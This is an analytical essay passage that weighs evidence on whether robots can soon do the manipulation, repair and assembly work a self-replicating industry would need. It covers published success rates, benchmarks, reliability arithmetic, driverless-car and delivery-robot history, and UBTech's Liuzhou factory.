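| Apollo 2 with a five-fingered hand | Unscrew a light bulb | 92% |
| | Tie a trash bag | 44% |
| | Ziplock bag | 40% |
| | Screw in a light bulb | 36% |
| | Use a dustpan | 32% |
| Two-armed Franka robot with two-fingered grippers | Precise insertion | 89.6% |
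| | Gather varied tools into a kit | 78.9% |
| | General pick and place | 74.2% |

All eleven results come from the same trained model, so the differences reflect the tasks and the robot bodies. Neither account of the chart gives the number of trials. Every rate for the five-fingered hand is a multiple of 4%, which would fit 25 trials per task. If that guess is right, the robot screwed in the bulb 9 times out of 25, and its true success rate could plausibly be from 20% to 55%. Even so, the gap between screwing in and unscrewing is much too large to be due to chance.

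Google DeepMind's product page *Gemini Robotics 2* gives screwing in a light bulb as an example of the delicate actions the model makes possible. The robot can do this, but it fails almost two times out of three. Google DeepMind's undated page *Gemini Robotics 2.5* claims "human-level dexterity" for a later version but gives no figures.

### New tasks, rooms and robots

Robots in a self-replicating industry would keep encountering new parts and faults. Ai and colleagues report that π0.7's success rate drops to 60–80% when the task, or the combination of task and robot, is new.

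Robots seem to handle new rooms better than new tasks. The team tested π0.7 on robots in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in the training data, using 14 sequences of three to six instructions, such as tidying objects or wiping up a spill. π0.7 followed a much larger share of the instructions than the company's earlier models did. It could also do some short tasks that the team had collected no recordings of, including pressing the plunger of a French press and wiping a pair of headphones.

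Robots needed help with longer tasks that were new to them. *π0.7* (2026), Physical Intelligence's announcement of the model, reports that a robot asked to put a sweet potato in an air fryer completed only part of the task, after a few false starts. It did much better when a person talked it through the steps ("open the air fryer", "pick up the sweet potato"). The team then used the spoken instructions from several such sessions to train the model that chooses the next step. After that, the robot did about as well on its own as it had with a person's guidance.

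Coaching a robot with verbal instructions takes little effort because nobody has to steer its arms, but it works only if the robot can already do each step. The instruction "tighten the bolt until it's snug" is of little use to a robot that has never felt or seen a snug bolt.

The amount of training data also makes it hard to tell what is new to a model. When the team searched for the source of π0.7's knowledge of air fryers, it found two recordings of a robot closing one and some examples in a public dataset. Ai and colleagues accept that the model may mostly be recombining skills it has seen elsewhere, and argue that this is what generalisation is. That seems fair for household tasks, but it is less reassuring for industrial work if the data lacks the skills to recombine.

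Google DeepMind's earlier results show a similar pattern. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* reports that the model of the same name had an average progress score of 0.83 on tasks like those in its training, 0.81 when the scene looked different, and 0.70 when the task was new. The score fell to 0.54 in the test of action generalisation, where the model had to move in new ways.

Moving a skill to a different robot is another kind of novelty, and it matters for replication because an industry would use many kinds of machine. Physical Intelligence had recorded shirt folding on small, light arms. It tested whether π0.7 could fold shirts with a pair of much heavier industrial arms, for which the company had no laundry recordings. For comparison, ten of the company's most experienced operators tried the same task by remote control. They averaged 375 hours of practice at steering robots but had never folded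 a shirt with these arms, and they got no warm-up.

The operators succeeded 80.6% of the time and the model 80%. The paper reports three attempts per operator, for a total of 30. No number of successes out of 30 comes to 80.6%, so one of these figures must be slightly off. With so few attempts, the operators' true rate could be anywhere from about 63% to 91%. This is good evidence that the model is roughly as good as a skilled operator on a first try. The robot is still less reliable than a person folding a shirt by hand, who would hardly ever fail.

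Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) tests how quickly a smaller model, which runs on the robot itself, can learn to control an unfamiliar body. It reports results for two robots introduced late in the model's training. With the smallest amount of data per task, the model succeeded 6.7% of the time on one robot and 24.4% on the other. With the largest amount, the rates were 53.3% and 75.6%. The previous version reached only 6.7% and 33.3%. Parada says adapting the model to a new two-armed robot typically takes a few hours and fewer than 200 examples. That greatly reduces the work of adaptation, but a robot that fails a quarter or half of the time would still need a person to deal with its failures.

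### Speed and human help

Labour closure depends on how much human time a robot uses, which a success rate doesn't measure. Ai and colleagues compare π0.7's speed with that of their own specialist models, not with that of a person working by hand. DeepMind's chart doesn't show speed, and Parada acknowledges that the robots still have to get faster.

A trial with paying businesses comes closer to measuring how much human help robots need. RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026), a short news article based on Physical Intelligence's claims, describes a laundry robot at a cleaning business that ran on an earlier model, π0.6, and worked autonomously 92% of the time. In a warehouse, another robot with the same model packaged 165 items an hour, but the article gives no human rate for comparison.

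If each robot needs help 8% of the time, one remote operator could in theory look after about twelve robots. The number would be smaller in practice because two robots will sometimes need help at once.

A robot that works unattended also has to detect when something has gone wrong. DeepMind sells a separate planning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, that monitors the work and chooses the next step. Utomo reports, from the company's figures, that the model is 82.4% accurate at judging from video whether a task has succeeded. It is 57.4% accurate at identifying which of five stages a task has reached, well ahead of the general-purpose models in the comparison. At the first rate, a robot with this planner would be wrong about whether it had finished roughly one time in six, so on an assembly line it might pass on a faulty part or take apart a good one.

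### Independent tests

All the results above come from developers who tested their own models and decided which tasks to include, how to arrange the objects and what counted as success. The results can still be true, and DeepMind deserves credit for publishing rates as low as 32%.

Utomo looked for comparable numbers from other companies in August 2026 and found very little. Figure, which makes humanoid robots, had published videos but no success rates, and Tesla had published no success rates for its Optimus robot. She also quotes a commenter who works on these models and complains that nearly all of them now score about 95% on popular benchmarks such as LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks, so most companies and researchers use their own tests.

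Outside groups have designed several better tests. In RoboArena, evaluators at different universities run two unnamed models on the same kind of robot, one after the other, and say which did better. This makes it hard for a developer to tune a model to the test, though a factory can't learn from a ranking how often the winner fails. BEHAVIOR simulates a thousand household activities, many of them long. The task boards of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology are the closest to industrial work. They have pegs, gears, threaded fasteners, belts, cables and connectors for a robot to fit and remove. Any laboratory can build the same board, so different laboratories can compare their robots on the same task.

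None of the figures given above for π0.7 and Gemini Robotics 2 come from these tests. If someone other than the developer tested one model on all the task boards, the results would be better evidence about machine building than another kitchen test.

### Skills for building and repairing machines

Some of the skills on DeepMind's chart are useful in a workshop. Most assembly jobs involve gathering tools into a kit and picking up loose objects, and the gripper robot succeeded at each about three times out of four. It succeeded at precise insertion almost 90% of the time. The task most similar to turning a threaded fastener is changing a light bulb. If the two steps are independent, a robot that unscrews the old bulb 92% of the time and screws in the new one 36% of the time will replace a bulb about one time in three.

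Neither DeepMind's chart nor Ai and colleagues' task list includes tightening a bolt to a set torque, routing a cable through a housing, pressing a bearing onto a shaft, or welding. Neither tests whether a robot can work out why a machine has stopped and what to take apart, which is often the hard part of a repair. Physical Intelligence has worked separately on precise tasks, and in March 2026 it announced a way to speed them up with a few hours of reinforcement learning. That kind of training may matter more for assembly than breadth does.

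Tolerances also differ greatly. In the shirt-folding test, the robot gets the points for a fold if the edge lands within five inches of its target, though it also needs top marks for the final appearance to count as a success. A ball bearing and its shaft have to match to roughly a hundredth of a millimetre, more than ten thousand times finer. In a factory, fixtures and machine tools provide much of that accuracy so the robot's hands don't have to, but a person or a robot must still set up the fixtures.

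The robots' tasks are also much shorter than some repairs. The new kitchen tasks took up to five minutes, and DeepMind describes its longest sequences as lasting several minutes and involving hundreds of decisions. Physical Intelligence says its memory system allows tasks of more than ten minutes. Rebuilding a gearbox can take days, and an error in the first hour may not show up until the end.

### Hands and touch

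Robotics researchers disagree about whether robots are limited mainly by their hardware or their software. If the problem is mainly software, better models could make existing robots much more useful within a few years, but if the hands are inadequate, someone will have to invent better ones and then manufacture millions of them.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, argued in a 2025 essay that hands are a serious obstacle. *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a debate between Cotra and Lee, includes a summary of his argument by the moderator, Clara Collier. Human dexterity depends on a very rich sense of touch. Robots lack sensors that can measure the same signals, so developers cannot record the data needed to train a model to use those signals.

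If Brooks is right, even a million more hours of video would leave out the most important information, which comes from touch. A video of someone tightening a screw shows where the fingers go, but not how hard they press or the slight change in resistance when the thread catches. A screw that has gone in crooked can look almost the same as a straight one for the first turn, although a mechanic feels the difference at once. People with cold, numb fingers fumble with a button even when they are looking right at it.

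Collier also reports hearing the counterargument that a robot hand could get enough information by combining a simple pressure sensor with infrared or other sensors, even if it never feels things the way a person does. A self-driving car's cameras likewise can't do everything a human eye does, but the car can add lidar and radar, which people don't have.

Recent results give this reply some support. Ai and colleagues list camera images and joint positions as inputs for π0.7, but no touch sensors, and all its robots have simple two-fingered grippers. With this equipment it peels vegetables, folds shirts and makes espresso. DeepMind's gripper robot had its best result on precise insertion, which might seem to require touch. Wrist cameras can show much of what a person would detect by touch, and force sensors in an arm can detect a jammed peg even if the fingers have no sensors.

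Utomo draws a stronger conclusion from DeepMind's chart: that the five-fingered hand's extra joints led to worse results on fine work. The chart can't show this, because the hand and the gripper did different tasks. Nobody reported how often a two-fingered gripper can tie a trash bag, for example. Complex hands are plausibly harder for software to control, since Google DeepMind lists control of robots with many joints as a known weakness of its smaller model. But the hand may also have done worse because its tasks were harder.

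The light bulb results are consistent with both sides of the dispute. Utomo suggests that unscrewing a bulb tolerates error, while screwing one in requires the robot to keep it aligned while applying torque. Brooks would expect a robot without a sense of touch to struggle with this kind of job, but more practice might also help, and a single success rate can't separate the two explanations.

Having a skilled person steer the robot is a better way to tell whether its body or its software limits its performance. If the person succeeds where the model fails, the body was good enough and the software was the problem. If both fail, the problem is more likely the body, or perhaps the controls. In the shirt-folding test, the model did about as well as operators making a first attempt with the same arms. By Utomo's account, however, DeepMind's planning model scored 74% when a human operator carried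 out its instructions and 60% when a robot model did, which suggests that software still had room to improve. We would learn much more from running this comparison on screws, cables and connectors.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, leans towards the view that software limits robots more than hardware does. She compares humanoids with self-driving cars, where she thinks software was also the main obstacle. But she is unsure about robot hands, and would like to know whether someone could build a great one for $100 million, which would mean that cost is the problem, or whether nobody knows how. In Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task*, two researchers at Physical Intelligence say more firmly that intelligence, not hardware, has held robotics back. They may well be right, but their company develops the software, and Sequoia has invested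 in the company.

Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has covered self-driving cars and delivery robots, puts more emphasis on the robot's body. He thinks today's humanoids are far worse than people at handling objects. He also points to durability, which none of the success rates measure. A hand that works well isn't much use if a motor wears out after a week and it has to go back to the factory. In a self-replicating system, every repair also takes labour away from building the next copy.

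Still, Lee thinks cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks, perhaps after people redesigned the world's machines with bigger knobs. This matters for self-replication because a robot industry could choose parts that suit its own robots, such as connectors that click into place and bolts with tapered tips that guide them into their holes. The laboratory replicators similarly relied on magnets and shaped blocks. Redesigning parts would help least at the start, when robots would be working with industry's existing machines.

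### Data and compute

Robot models are small compared with the largest language models and take less computing to train. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, found that the largest manipulation models use about 1% of the training compute of frontier models in other domains. Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker that funds work on AI safety, cites this finding as a sign that compute does not currently limit robotic manipulation. Data is more likely to be the limiting factor.

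Developers of language models could start with a huge stock of text that people had already written, but there is no comparable stock of recorded robot movements. Someone has to own a robot, set up a task and usually steer the robot through it, so an hour of good data takes at least an hour of skilled work. A thousand robots recording ten hours a day would produce about 3.7 million hours of data in a year, but they would need many operators.

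The 1% figure has other possible explanations, which could all apply at once. Robotics companies may have less money to spend on chips. Robots also have to react in a fraction of a second, which favours small models, and these take less compute to train. Even so, if data were plentiful, developers could increase training compute a hundredfold using chips that other parts of the AI industry already buy. Progress could then be much faster than it has been recently.

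The variety of a robot's training data may matter more than the amount. Ai and colleagues trained one version of π0.7 without the 20% of their robot data that covered the widest range of tasks, and another without a random 20%. On new short tasks, the version without the most varied data did much worse than the full model, while the other did about as well. So another million recordings of shirt folding would probably do little to help a robot repair a pump.

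In a separate experiment, the team trained models on the best 30%, 50%, and 80% of its laundry recordings, and on all of them. Adding weaker recordings kept improving performance when the data was labeled for speed and quality, but could make it worse when the data was unlabeled. The labels lower the cost of collecting data because they make robots' failed attempts and clumsy operators' recordings useful for training.

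Coefficient Giving expects that the data shortage could ease quickly as companies put more robots to work and simulations improve. Working robots would produce recordings as a by-product, which would lead to better models and then to more working robots. For this to start, the robots must already be good enough for someone to want them. They will also collect data mainly on the jobs they can do, so laundry robots won't provide recordings of bearing replacement. Those recordings will have to come from somewhere else, and if Brooks is right about touch, making them will require sensors that most robots don't have.

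## Why success on a narrow task is weak evidence

A robot folding a shirt or building a cardboard box is weak evidence that robots will soon do all the work that replication needs, because robots have often learned one job long before they could do the jobs around it. A welding arm in a car plant can repeat the same weld for years and still be no use for repairing the arm next to it. The weight we give a success should depend on how surprising that success would be if self-replicating industry were still a long way off.

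### How far a result should move a forecast

The weight of a piece of evidence E is its likelihood ratio:

P(E | near) / P(E | far)

The top of the ratio is the chance of seeing E if replication is near, say within ten years, and the bottom is the chance of seeing E if replication is further off. Under Bayes' rule, the odds after seeing E are the earlier odds multiplied by this ratio, so a ratio of 1 leaves the forecast unchanged.

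Suppose a company releases a polished film of a robot doing one task. (All numbers here are invented.) The chance of seeing such a film might be 0.9 if self-replication is near and 0.7 if it is far off, because companies can make good films either way. The film is therefore about 1.3 times as likely (0.9/0.7) if replication is near, so someone who gave that a 10% chance should raise it to 12.5%.

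Now suppose independent auditors give a robot a set of industrial tasks its developer has never seen, and it passes. Even if replication is near, the robot might have only a 0.5 chance of passing, since it could fail for many reasons. If replication is far, the chance might be 0.02. The ratio of these chances is 25, which should raise the 10% forecast to about 74%.

The audit is stronger evidence than even ten films because it would be so unlikely if replication were far away. The films' combined ratio would be about 12 if they were independent, but they aren't. Once one company has made such a film, others will probably make similar ones whether or not replication is near, so the later films add very little evidence.

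Failing an easy test is more informative than passing it, because a robot industry that can't do one simple job can't do all the jobs that replication requires. With the same numbers, the chance that no company can produce the film is 0.1 if replication is near and 0.3 if it is far. If no such film existed, the odds that replication is near would fall to a third of what they were.

### Tasks that developers choose

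Developers usually choose which task to show and which attempt to publish. Google DeepMind's robot succeeds at screwing in a light bulb 36% of the time. If a crew filmed ten attempts, it would have about a 99% chance of recording at least one success, and viewers who saw only that success couldn't tell this robot from one that succeeds every time.

The choice of task can also mislead because people judge a task's difficulty by how hard it is for them. In Cotra and Lee's debate, Lee says dancing is fairly easy for robots, while picking something up without crushing it is difficult. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, doesn't count dancing as practical work if the robot makes exactly the same moves each time in a place where nothing changes.

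### People out of view

A person may be doing part of the robot's work in a demonstration. Brooks claims that humanoid companies teleoperate their robots in every live demonstration of manipulation, although their films show robots working alone. He cites no specific incident and has co-founded companies that make other kinds of robots, so his claim is expert opinion, not documented evidence.

Human help is better documented for driverless taxis. Cruise, which General Motors owned, admitted that people intervened a few per cent of the time. Waymo, which Alphabet owns, has remote staff who advise its cars. Brooks reports that Waymo also pays gig workers around $20 for small jobs such as closing a door a passenger left open.

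On 20 December 2025, a power cut turned off traffic lights in large parts of San Francisco, and stopped Waymo cars blocked many intersections. Waymo explained that its cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes send a request for a person to confirm. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and the requests came in faster than staff could answer them.

A robot's average need for help can be small while its peak need is large, which matters for labour closure. If a thousand robots share the same software, one unfamiliar situation can stop all of them at once.

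*Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) uses data from the state's regulator to count 161,824 stops for remote help by Waymo cars in the third quarter of 2026. That is an average of about 4 per 100 rides, or one every 200 miles. Brooks had reported a belief that cars needed advice every few miles, so this rate looks much better, unless the count leaves out many requests that cars make without stopping.

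### Prepared surroundings

A robot can also do well because the test closely matches its training. This helps explain why most recent models score so highly on LIBERO's simulated tasks. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that LIBERO's test tasks use the same objects, instructions and backgrounds as the training tasks. Only the starting positions differ, usually by too little to see.

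The team moved the objects further and ran three models again. Two of them, OpenVLA and π0, failed completely once an object was more than 0.2 simulator units from its usual place. Their arms kept reaching to where the object had been in training. The third, π0.5, handled shifts of up to about 0.4 units before it failed too.

Lighting can have a similar effect. In the *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) tests, some models' success rates fell by more than 60 percentage points when the light changed, while others fell by only about 10. The difference was largely due to a camera on the robot's wrist, which sees shapes from close up. This is encouraging, because adding a camera is much easier than retraining a model for every workshop.

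### Skills that don't carry over

Zhou and colleagues also changed the objects and the instructions. When they replaced a bottle of salad dressing with a can of alphabet soup, a model told to pick up the dressing picked up the soup. When they removed the bottle, the model grasped at the air. It even made nearly the same movements when the instruction was a meaningless string of letters.

In another test, a model could put a bowl on a stove and could turn the stove on, but it consistently failed when asked to do one and then the other. Industrial work consists largely of such combinations, so two separate successes are poor evidence that a robot can do a job that needs both skills.

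Objects that look familiar can also behave differently. In *Do VLAs Understand and Adapt to the Objects They Handle*, Xu (2026) made objects in LIBERO heavier, for instance by filling a mug with coffee. This raised the mug's simulated mass from 16.5 to 186.1 grams, and π0.5, which had handled the empty mug, dropped the full one. Xu tested six models on 23 tasks, and most lifted the heavier objects the same way as before and succeeded less often. Three did change their movements, but in response to the new wording or the changed picture, not the weight. Unlike people, none of the models lifted heavier objects more slowly.

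Both studies used simulations, and neither tested the newest models, such as π0.7 or Gemini Robotics 2. They are useful here mainly because they show how little a high score can mean. A model that has memorised a set of movements and one that has learned the task itself can both score 95% on the standard test, so the score barely helps to tell them apart.

### Minutes and months

Most demonstrations are short, but building a machine may take hundreds of steps, and one mistake can spoil the result. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of completing n steps without a mistake is pⁿ. For 500 steps, that chance is about 0.7% if each step succeeds 99% of the time, 61% at 99.9% and 95% at 99.99%.

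These figures assume that every mistake is final, which is too harsh if the robot can notice a mistake and try again. Let e be the chance of an error on each attempt, and d the share of errors that the robot catches and can undo. Each attempt then ends in one of three ways: the robot succeeds, it catches an error and starts the step again, or it carries on with a fault. If it can try as often as it needs to, the chance that the step ends well is

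(1 − e) / (1 − e × d)

The table shows how often a robot would complete all 500 steps.

| Success per attempt | Catches no errors | Catches 90% of errors | Catches 99% of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.7% | 60% | 95% |
| 99.9% | 61% | 95% | 99.5% |
| 99.99% | 95% | 99.5% | 99.95% |

Catching nine out of ten errors helps about as much as making 90% fewer. A clumsy robot that checks its work could therefore be more useful than a skilful one that doesn't. If a robot succeeded on 99% of attempts and caught 82.4% of its errors, matching the accuracy of Google DeepMind's monitoring model, it would finish the 500 steps about 41% of the time.

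The formula also overestimates success in other ways. A robot can't undo a stripped thread or a cracked bearing by trying again, and a worn gripper that drops a part once will probably drop it again. A robot that wrongly detects a failure loses time and may damage good work.

A short test can't show whether a robot is reliable enough. If a film shows 20 steps without a mistake, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 14%. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 10,000, a tester would need about 30,000 steps in a row without an error. At ten seconds a step, that would take 83 hours, which is practical, but the test wouldn't reveal parts that wear out after a few months.

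Some robots have lasted much longer. Brooks says that a Sawyer, a one-armed robot from his former company, Rethink Robotics, had run for 35,236 hours, or about four years without a break, when an Oregon factory shut it down in late 2025. A machine with a limited job can last for years, but one robot's record doesn't show how many others broke down earlier.

In *Getting Robots Deployed at Scale; Robot Demo Videos are Not Sufficient*, Brooks (2025) says he thinks a robot technology needs at least ten years after a laboratory demonstration to work 99.9% of the time, and ten more years for each further nine. Reaching 99.99% would therefore take at least 20 years. He offers this rule of thumb as a lesson from his career and gives no supporting data, so it is more useful as a warning than as a forecast.

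### Driverless cars

Driverless cars are a useful test of such warnings because they have been in development long enough to show both the early successes and what followed. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks recalls a 1987 talk by the German engineer Ernst Dickmanns that showed a car driving itself on a freeway outside Munich. In 2007 a US military research agency held a contest that convinced many people such cars could be practical. In 2012 Brooks rode in a Google car on Highway 101 near San Francisco and got back safely.

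By 2017, many executives were promising driverless cars within a few years. Brooks collected 20 of their predictions, and 18 had come due by the end of 2025. By his count none had come true, though his definition of driverless is strict and excludes cars with remote helpers. Cruise suspended its service in late 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had hit, and General Motors shut the service down the next year. Lee recalls that Waymo's software handled 99% of cases correctly ten years ago, but that it was very hard to predict when the software would reach 99.99%.

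Growth was fast once Waymo's robotaxi service worked well enough. Waymo provided about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*, and it announced 500,000 a week in March 2026. By December 2026 it was operating in 15 markets.

But growth hasn't been smooth since. Waymo's *2025 year in review* (2025) said the company was on a path to a million rides a week by the end of 2026. In November, according to the forecasting company FutureSearch, a spokesperson still put the figure at "over half a million". Waymo had a record September in California, where Hubbard counts about 357,000 rides a week, up 50% in a year. In the third quarter, however, its cars drove almost half their miles there without a passenger.

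The cars also still have trouble with unusual roads. Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, reports that three Waymos drove into a construction zone on 5 November. California then banned the company's driverless cars from its freeways, and Waymo suspended freeway rides in all its markets. The company said there had been no injuries or collisions. The construction zone was on US 101, the highway where Brooks had his successful ride 14 years earlier. The early demonstrations mostly tested whether a car could follow a clear lane, which is a different skill from working out where to go when cones block it.

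Pessimists have also been wrong. Brooks predicted in 2018 that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service that let riders freely choose pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. By the start of 2025 he acknowledged that Waymo's service in San Francisco looked and felt like this, though people helped remotely. In January 2026 he wrote that Tesla was not on a path to a real service. Tesla Mag's *Robotaxi au Texas* (2026) reports that by November 2026 the Texas register of vehicles that may operate without a driver listed 1,302 Teslas and 1,297 Waymos. A registered car may not be in service, but Tesla progressed faster than Brooks expected.

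It isn't clear whether robots that build machines will take more or less time to develop than self-driving cars did. A car has three main controls, while a humanoid has around 80 joints, according to Brooks. But a car's mistake can kill someone, so it must be extremely reliable before it can drive unsupervised. A mistake by a factory robot behind a fence may only waste a part, so companies could start using industrial robots at a much lower level of reliability, as long as the robots can find and fix most of their mistakes.

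### Delivery robots

Starship's delivery robots had a simpler job. These wheeled boxes carry groceries and meals along pavements at about four miles an hour. Starship Technologies built its first prototype in August 2014, began its first commercial service in Milton Keynes, England, in 2018, and launched on an American campus, George Mason University, in 2019. Lee visited the university the following year, and the robots seemed to work so well that he wrote they were about to be everywhere.

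Starship Technologies' delivery robots spread, but slowly. Based on the company's running totals, it made about 1.8 million deliveries in 2022, 1.6 million in 2023, 1.3 million in 2024 and 2.5 million in 2025. Its *Autonomous Delivery Moves Into the Mainstream* (2026) announced the ten-millionth delivery in April 2026 and said the company had more than 3,000 robots at over 300 locations in eight countries. That is a real business, but 3,000 robots is not many after 12 years of work on a simple machine.

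Lee doesn't know exactly why growth was slow, but he suspects unreliable robots, repairs, the human labour needed for maintenance, and thin profit margins. Starship says its robots work "without active human supervision", but it doesn't give the number of people who load, clean, repair and retrieve them in its announcement. If the fleet had 3,000 robots throughout 2025, each made only two or three deliveries a day by a rough calculation, which supports Lee's point about margins.

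Demand on campuses can be much higher. Axios' *A new class of delivery bots heads to campus* (2026) reports that 125 robots from another company, Avride, typically make about 1,500 deliveries a day at Ohio State University, or 12 per robot. Similar robots may be worth using in one place but not in another, and a demonstration of their driving ability can't show where they are worth using.

### The case for counting narrow successes

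Only the whole system has to copy itself, so it could consist of thousands of kinds of specialised machine, each doing one job in conditions that suit it. Preparing the surroundings is good engineering, and a robot that needs every part in exactly the right place is useful if another machine puts the parts there. On this view, each narrow success means one fewer job needs people, and enough successes would leave none.

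Lee expects industry to develop in roughly this direction but still leave people with essential work. For most tasks, he says, a simple robot that does 90% of the job is cheaper and easier to repair than a humanoid, and a person can bring it the box of parts. He expects specialised machines to take over 95 to 99% of many jobs while people do the rest. The argument for narrow machines therefore depends on who or what does the remaining work, including setting up the machines and designing new ones. If AI systems could design specialised machines quickly and cheaply, that remaining work might shrink much faster than it has in the past.

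Ajeya Cotra gives a different reason to take recent successes seriously. Language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing at around the same time because their developers trained them on a very broad range of text. She expects general-purpose robots to learn mining, construction and repair together in a similar way, once developers train them on enough kinds of work. If she is right, progress could look slow until a model passes some level of general ability, and then robots could become able to do many jobs within a few years.

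The value of a demonstration as evidence depends partly on how the robot came to be able to do the task. Suppose two robots fit the same gear equally well. One runs a program that engineers wrote for that gear, and the other runs a model that learned hundreds of tasks and had little practice with gears. Films of the two might look identical, but the second result has a higher likelihood ratio because it would be much less likely if broad training didn't work for robots.

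Some evidence of broad learning already exists. π0.5 has a larger architecture and more varied training data than the other two models that Zhou and colleagues tested. When they moved the objects in one group of tasks, π0.5 succeeded 38% of the time, while the others never did. π0.7 likewise relied on varied data to handle new tasks. But Xu found that training on robot data often made information about an object's weight and fragility harder to find in a model's representation of the words for that object. Broad training has helped, but it doesn't yet produce the understanding of physical objects that Cotra's argument depends on.

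A steady trend across many narrow tests is also much better evidence than any one of them. A developer can choose one flattering task, but a rise in the success rate from 20% to 80% over several years, on a fixed set of 200 tasks that someone else chose, is harder to explain away. Waymo's safety data are valuable for a similar reason. Its reported collisions in California fell from 291 to 201 in one quarter while its cars drove 18% more miles, and the collision rate was the lowest of the seven quarters for which Hubbard had comparable figures. Trends can still mislead, because the remaining cases may be harder than the ones already solved, as Waymo found on its way from 99% to 99.99%.

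### Narrow results worth tracking

The most valuable narrow results are for jobs a production line cannot run without, such as fitting cables and connectors, replacing worn cutting tools, and clearing jams. Another robot that folds laundry would add little, but a robot that could change tools in an unfamiliar machining cell would remove one of the reasons such cells still need an operator.

Another useful measure is how much data and human effort each new task takes. If the hundredth task takes as much work as the first, developers are building a collection of specialized systems, and covering all of industry would take an enormous amount of work. If the hundredth takes a few minutes of practice, Cotra's comparison with language models becomes much more convincing. The data and effort needed per task could fall for years before any robot did something that looked impressive on film.

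For robots already at work, the best single measure is how much human time they use, including time spent on repairs, both on average and in the busiest hour. Waymo's rate of remote assistance was 4.9 stops per 1,000 miles in both the second and third quarters of 2026, so its need for help grew in proportion to its mileage. If a robot industry needed help at a constant rate like this, doubling its size would double the number of human helpers it needed, just as it would double its need for imported parts.

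Repeated tests on the same tasks would be more useful if testers varied the objects' positions and weights and published every failure. If robots still can't fit a connector after years of effort and much more training data, that would be a good reason to expect self-replication to take longer, whatever else they have learned to do.

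## Robots working in factories that make robots

Several companies advertise factories where robots build robots. In the humanoid robot factories that opened in 2026, machines do much of the assembly, but people still work on the lines and outside suppliers make many of the most important parts. The clearest case of humanoids helping to make humanoids is a plant in southern China, where the robots mostly move boxes and materials.

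### Fanuc's older example

Fanuc, a Japanese maker of industrial robot arms, has used arms to build other arms since 2001. In 2003, Christopher Null and Brian Caulfield reported in the magazine *Business 2.0* that Fanuc's plant made about 50 robots a day and could run unsupervised for up to 30 days.

Running a plant for a month without supervision requires very good engineering but not general-purpose robots. People still have to restock supplies, replace worn tools and repair breakdowns between runs. Fanuc also makes motors and controllers, so it probably makes a larger share of its own parts than most humanoid companies do, though it still has to buy materials and chips.

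Robots have worked in factories that make robots for twenty-five years, and this hasn't led to a self-replicating industry. News of another such factory is therefore little evidence that replication is near, with a likelihood ratio close to 1. A new factory would be more informative if its robots did the jobs that people still do in older ones.

### UBTech's plant in Liuzhou

UBTech, a robot maker based in Shenzhen, opened a humanoid plant in the southern Chinese city of Liuzhou on 12 September 2026. Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes* (2026) gives the plant's planned capacity as more than 10,000 robots a year and its production rate as one every 10 minutes. The plant makes the Walker S, which has legs, and the Cruzr, which has wheels under a humanoid upper body. The Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita describes the plant as an example of machines entering a cycle of self-replication.

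*İnsansı robotlar kendi fabrikalarını kurdu*, in the Turkish newspaper Sözcü, notes that both production figures are design targets. They imply that the plant will be idle most of the time. At 10 minutes each, 10,000 robots take 1,667 hours, or about 208 eight-hour shifts. A line running day and night at this speed would make over 52,000 a year. UBTech may not expect to sell that many, but the planned output seems to fit a factory with one daytime shift much better than one that runs without people.

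Gasgoo reports that Cruzr robots work alongside human staff in the plant, where they stack and unstack pallets and load and carry materials. For assembly, UBTech uses collaborative arms (robot arms designed to work safely near people), other manipulators, driverless vehicles and workbenches that rotate 360 degrees. Sözcü reports that human workers still do some of the precision assembly.

Assembling each humanoid means driving more than 2,000 screws, which workers do with the help of collaborative arms, according to Kiến Thức's *UBTECH mở nhà máy, cứ 10 phút ra một robot hình người*, a Vietnamese news report. At full speed, that is more than three screws a second. If each screw takes ten seconds, at least 33 stations must be driving screws at all times. Liuzhou could need far fewer stations if suppliers deliver joints and hands already assembled, because the suppliers' workers and machines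 would drive those screws instead.

Nobody has reported a humanoid driving these screws, which is consistent with the trouble Google DeepMind's humanoid had screwing in a light bulb. The humanoids in Liuzhou have jobs that suit them better, because a box can usually be placed a centimetre off without harm.

### The 16,123 robots

News reports about the plant often add that UBTech sold 16,123 humanoids in the first half of 2026. Rzeczpospolita puts the company's revenue for that period at $178.8 million. That is about $11,000 per robot, which seems very cheap for a full-size industrial humanoid.

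The calculation is wrong because the $178.8 million is UBTech's total revenue, which includes money from cat litter boxes, garden machinery and other products, and because most of the 16,123 robots are not full-size humanoids. Some reports give the revenue as $188.5 million, which is the same RMB1.27 billion converted at a different exchange rate.

UBTECH's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) reports sales of 921 full-size humanoids and RMB590.3 million in revenue from them, or about RMB641,000 ($95,000) each. The average robot price must be lower, because the revenue includes services that the filing doesn't list separately.

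HK01's *2026年上半年人形機械人銷量TOP10 優必選出貨逾1.6萬台位居榜首* (2026) counts the other 15,202 as smaller or simpler models. UBTech's filing reports RMB32.7 million in revenue from a category that seems to match and includes a desktop robot for schools. If the categories are the same, these robots sold for about RMB2,150 ($320) each and brought in about 5% of UBTech's humanoid revenue, though they made up 94% of the humanoids it sold.

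An outside count supports this reading. *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot* (The Standard, 2026) reports that Counterpoint Research ranks UBTech fourth in the world by humanoid shipments, behind a company that shipped just over 7,000. Counterpoint therefore cannot have counted all 16,123.

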